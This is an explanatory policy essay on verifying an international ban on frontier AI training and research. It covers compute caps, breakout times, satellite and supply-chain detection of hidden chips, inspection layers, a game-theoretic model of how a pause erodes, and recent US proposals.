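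The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a better precedent for a numerical cap on AI training. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which made the largest warheads harder to develop but still allowed smaller tests. A cap on training would be harder to verify, because no instrument can measure a training run from another country the way seismometers can detect an underground explosion.

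### How long a forbidden training run takes

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that 4 × 10¹⁴ of these are useful. The time for a forbidden run is then

10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| H100s | Time for 10²² operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
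| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The largest unmonitored cluster, with 16 chips, would take 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, to break the rule. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the same cluster because they assume less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, and chips that are busy half the time.

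Training takes less time as methods improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, developers would need 27 times fewer operations, and 16 chips could match the result of today's 10²⁴-operation run in about 67 days. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as training.

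At a declared site with 100,000 chips, a government that expelled the inspectors could complete a run above the cap of 10²⁴ operations the same day. Breakout time would then be shorter than the time other states need to detect the move, agree on a response and carry it out. But the run would not produce superintelligence. Developers have been exceeding 10²⁴ operations for years, and nobody knows how many more a dangerous model would take. A run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy the same site for more than nine months. The cap is best understood as a tripwire, set well below the presumed danger so that other states have some time to act after a government crosses it.

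Scher and colleagues considered eliminating the chips, which would make breakout much slower because a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are useful and because they think monitoring can work. Gathering chips at known sites also makes it easier for other countries to disable them, which they treat as an advantage in their draft. A government that fears attack may see this as a risk, as Iran did with its military bases.

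### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors can watch only the chips they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s.

Cooling equipment is the main reason large data centres are easier to spot than small ones. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks like any other. In the only open test cited as evidence, an automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

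The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is therefore more than 600 times the draft's limit of 16 chips. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, costing roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, could finish a forbidden run in a month. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research suggests, and informers can report a site of any size. But an owner who tries hard to conceal a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

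Investigators could also use sales records to find chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 per cent, though it looked only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

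New chips are much easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors tracked every chip from these factories, they would only need to search for chips made before the agreement, which will wear out or become outdated.

A training limit higher than 10²⁴ operations would be easier to verify. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach that limit, so a violator would have to build a larger site, which satellites could probably see. But the higher limit would also let companies lawfully train far more capable models.

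### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are computing, preferably without learning the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this, which it calls layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Needs trustworthy designs; older chips may need replacing |
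| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and checks it against the declared work | Nobody has yet proved the technology |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs separate trusted computers and tests that are hard to fool |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how loyal the staff are to the project |
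| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected projects | Others cannot easily check the findings |

Inspectors can check a site's computing by combining power-meter readings with reruns of its calculations. The operator declares each job and hands over sealed records of it. Inspectors pick a few segments, rerun them on a small computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. The meters then help them judge whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the site could have done. If the jobs account for only half, the operator needs to explain the gap. This could reduce the transparency–security trade-off, because software can compare the records and report only whether they match.

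Inspectors could more cheaply connect chips with cables that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does. A training method that needs less communication would defeat this safeguard, so the draft agreement restricts research on such methods.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that the three technical layers can probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress. Ansari reports estimates that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on resident inspectors, informers and switching off any chips that nobody could check.

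The six layers also suit large violations better than small ones. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the draft's limit.

### Checking a ban on research

Almost no arms control treaty forbids research, but the draft agreement would restrict much AI research. The restrictions cover research on general training methods that make models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to train across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish forbidden work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed.

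*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how compliance could be checked. Monitoring chips is not much help, because much of the research needs few of them. One study found that researchers had developed about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. That is a tenth of the level at which the draft begins to monitor training, and eight H100s could perform that many operations in about four days. Scher regards clusters of this size as effectively undetectable.

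Researchers still need larger experiments to find out which ideas work in large models, and these experiments are easier to detect. Few people can advance the field, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands, and making the work a crime would deter most of them and their investors. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

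The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms. Some have precedents. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and the US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. An AI system might scan a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained a forbidden method. Less appealing mechanisms include sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' computers and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

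Automating AI research may disrupt these plans. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor these systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they were monitoring people. But a model can be copied, does not resign in protest as a human researcher might, and may run on unmonitored hardware. The 2025 draft assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. It warned that if this changed, inspectors would also have to monitor what models were doing for their users, which is harder and more intrusive. This warning matters more now because models have since taken on a growing share of research at the leading companies.

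### Why a pause may become harder to keep

Even an agreement that works at first may weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI development, one of them six months ahead. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The later the trailing country secretly resumes, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to reach the level at which the leader paused. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two has not changed.

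In the main example, computing power doubles every six months and the speed of research doubles every year. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years.

The model then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each and an open race 1.0. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2. If the other side catches it in time, both return to the race and it gets 1.0. Suppose monitoring would expose a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other side has *w* months to respond. The cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

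1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w.

Each government loses 27*m* by monitoring and gains 1.5 by cooperating. Neither will accept a loss greater than its gain, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Monitoring needed (m) | Will both pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
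| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The example agreement stops holding after month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below the minimum. That date depends heavily on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, which Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. A two-month delay in responding would end the agreement in month 10.9. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up so quickly that no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

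The model also assumes that the leader could not itself break out in less than 12 months, and that catching up with a paused rival is a decisive gain. The second assumption is debatable because, in the same simulation, a leader that did nothing until a three-year pause ended would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

"Holds" means only that neither government would expect to gain by cheating. That is little reassurance if a single success could be catastrophic, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require monitoring more than three times as intense as either government would pay for.

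The general point that growing stocks of chips erode a pause does not depend on these numbers. In the model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if the two countries also froze their computing power. The draft agreement would let its council limit annual chip production for this reason. Gan's result suggests that this provision is central, at least for a pause meant to last more than a year or two.

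### Proposals in Washington

The political proposals are less detailed. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

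A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, according to a September press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

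Under the bill's definition, developers may commit the crime before they know it, because they cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The draft treaty avoids this problem by counting operations. The bill's threshold of matching human performance is also so low that the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The temporary pause might stop a risky project before training, but it would also need a workable definition of "advanced" AI.

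Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. It has little chance in the present Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Sanders had already introduced a cruder measure in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. Inspectors could check a building site far more easily than an algorithm, and a halt would slow the growth in chips that worries Gan. But it would also delay data centres that serve harmless purposes.

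Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow development without a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

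In arms control terms, the plan combines a conditional ban on development with a delay on internal deployment. The evaluators would let the government see what happens inside companies, which it mostly can't do now, and they could verify the delay by checking records of the model's activity. The government would still have to decide which training runs were too risky before anyone had seen the results. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

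The wait could also reduce the United States' lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not wait and kept up their pace, three or four 60-day waits would erase that lead. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because in Gan's model a follower that learns largely from the leader slows down as it catches up.

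### Enforcement, lost benefits and power

Critics of a training ban can point out that inspectors would miss some violations, such as model weights stored on a drive or an experiment run on eight chips. Supporters can answer that monitoring only has to make cheating not worth the risk, and that a secret project to build superintelligence would probably need many more chips and people than a small experiment. This answer seems right for current methods, but it would fail if someone found a way to build very capable AI with little computing power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not survive such a discovery. They hope the research ban would prevent it, so the agreement depends heavily on the part that is hardest to verify.

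States could also leave openly. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. This is meant to give parties time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building. It would also give other parties far more warning than a forbidden training run at an existing site, which would take only a few days or hours.

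A halt would deprive people of the medicines, discoveries and cheaper services that better models might bring. The draft treaty limits this loss by keeping existing models in use and exempting safe specialised ones. Whether the remaining loss is justified depends on how likely catastrophe is, and experts differ widely on that. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that better AI is the best hope of reducing it, could accept their reasoning and still reject the treaty.

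The loss also depends on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues think it might last decades. Finke surveyed eight earlier international agreements and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole agreement would end. The paper recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Companies would have a strong incentive to meet those conditions on paper, and a country that was behind in AI might want to keep the limits after the danger had passed.

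The objection about power is harder to answer. Under the draft, two governments would decide who may train large models, and could interview researchers and track their employment. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but the surveillance would bring much less benefit if superintelligence is distant or impossible.

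Baker and colleagues suggest some protections, such as monitoring only very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any order to shut down chips. These would work fairly well for a limit on large training runs. Monitoring for a research ban couldn't be confined to large projects, because one person with an idea and a few chips could do the forbidden research, and the only way to look for that is to watch people.
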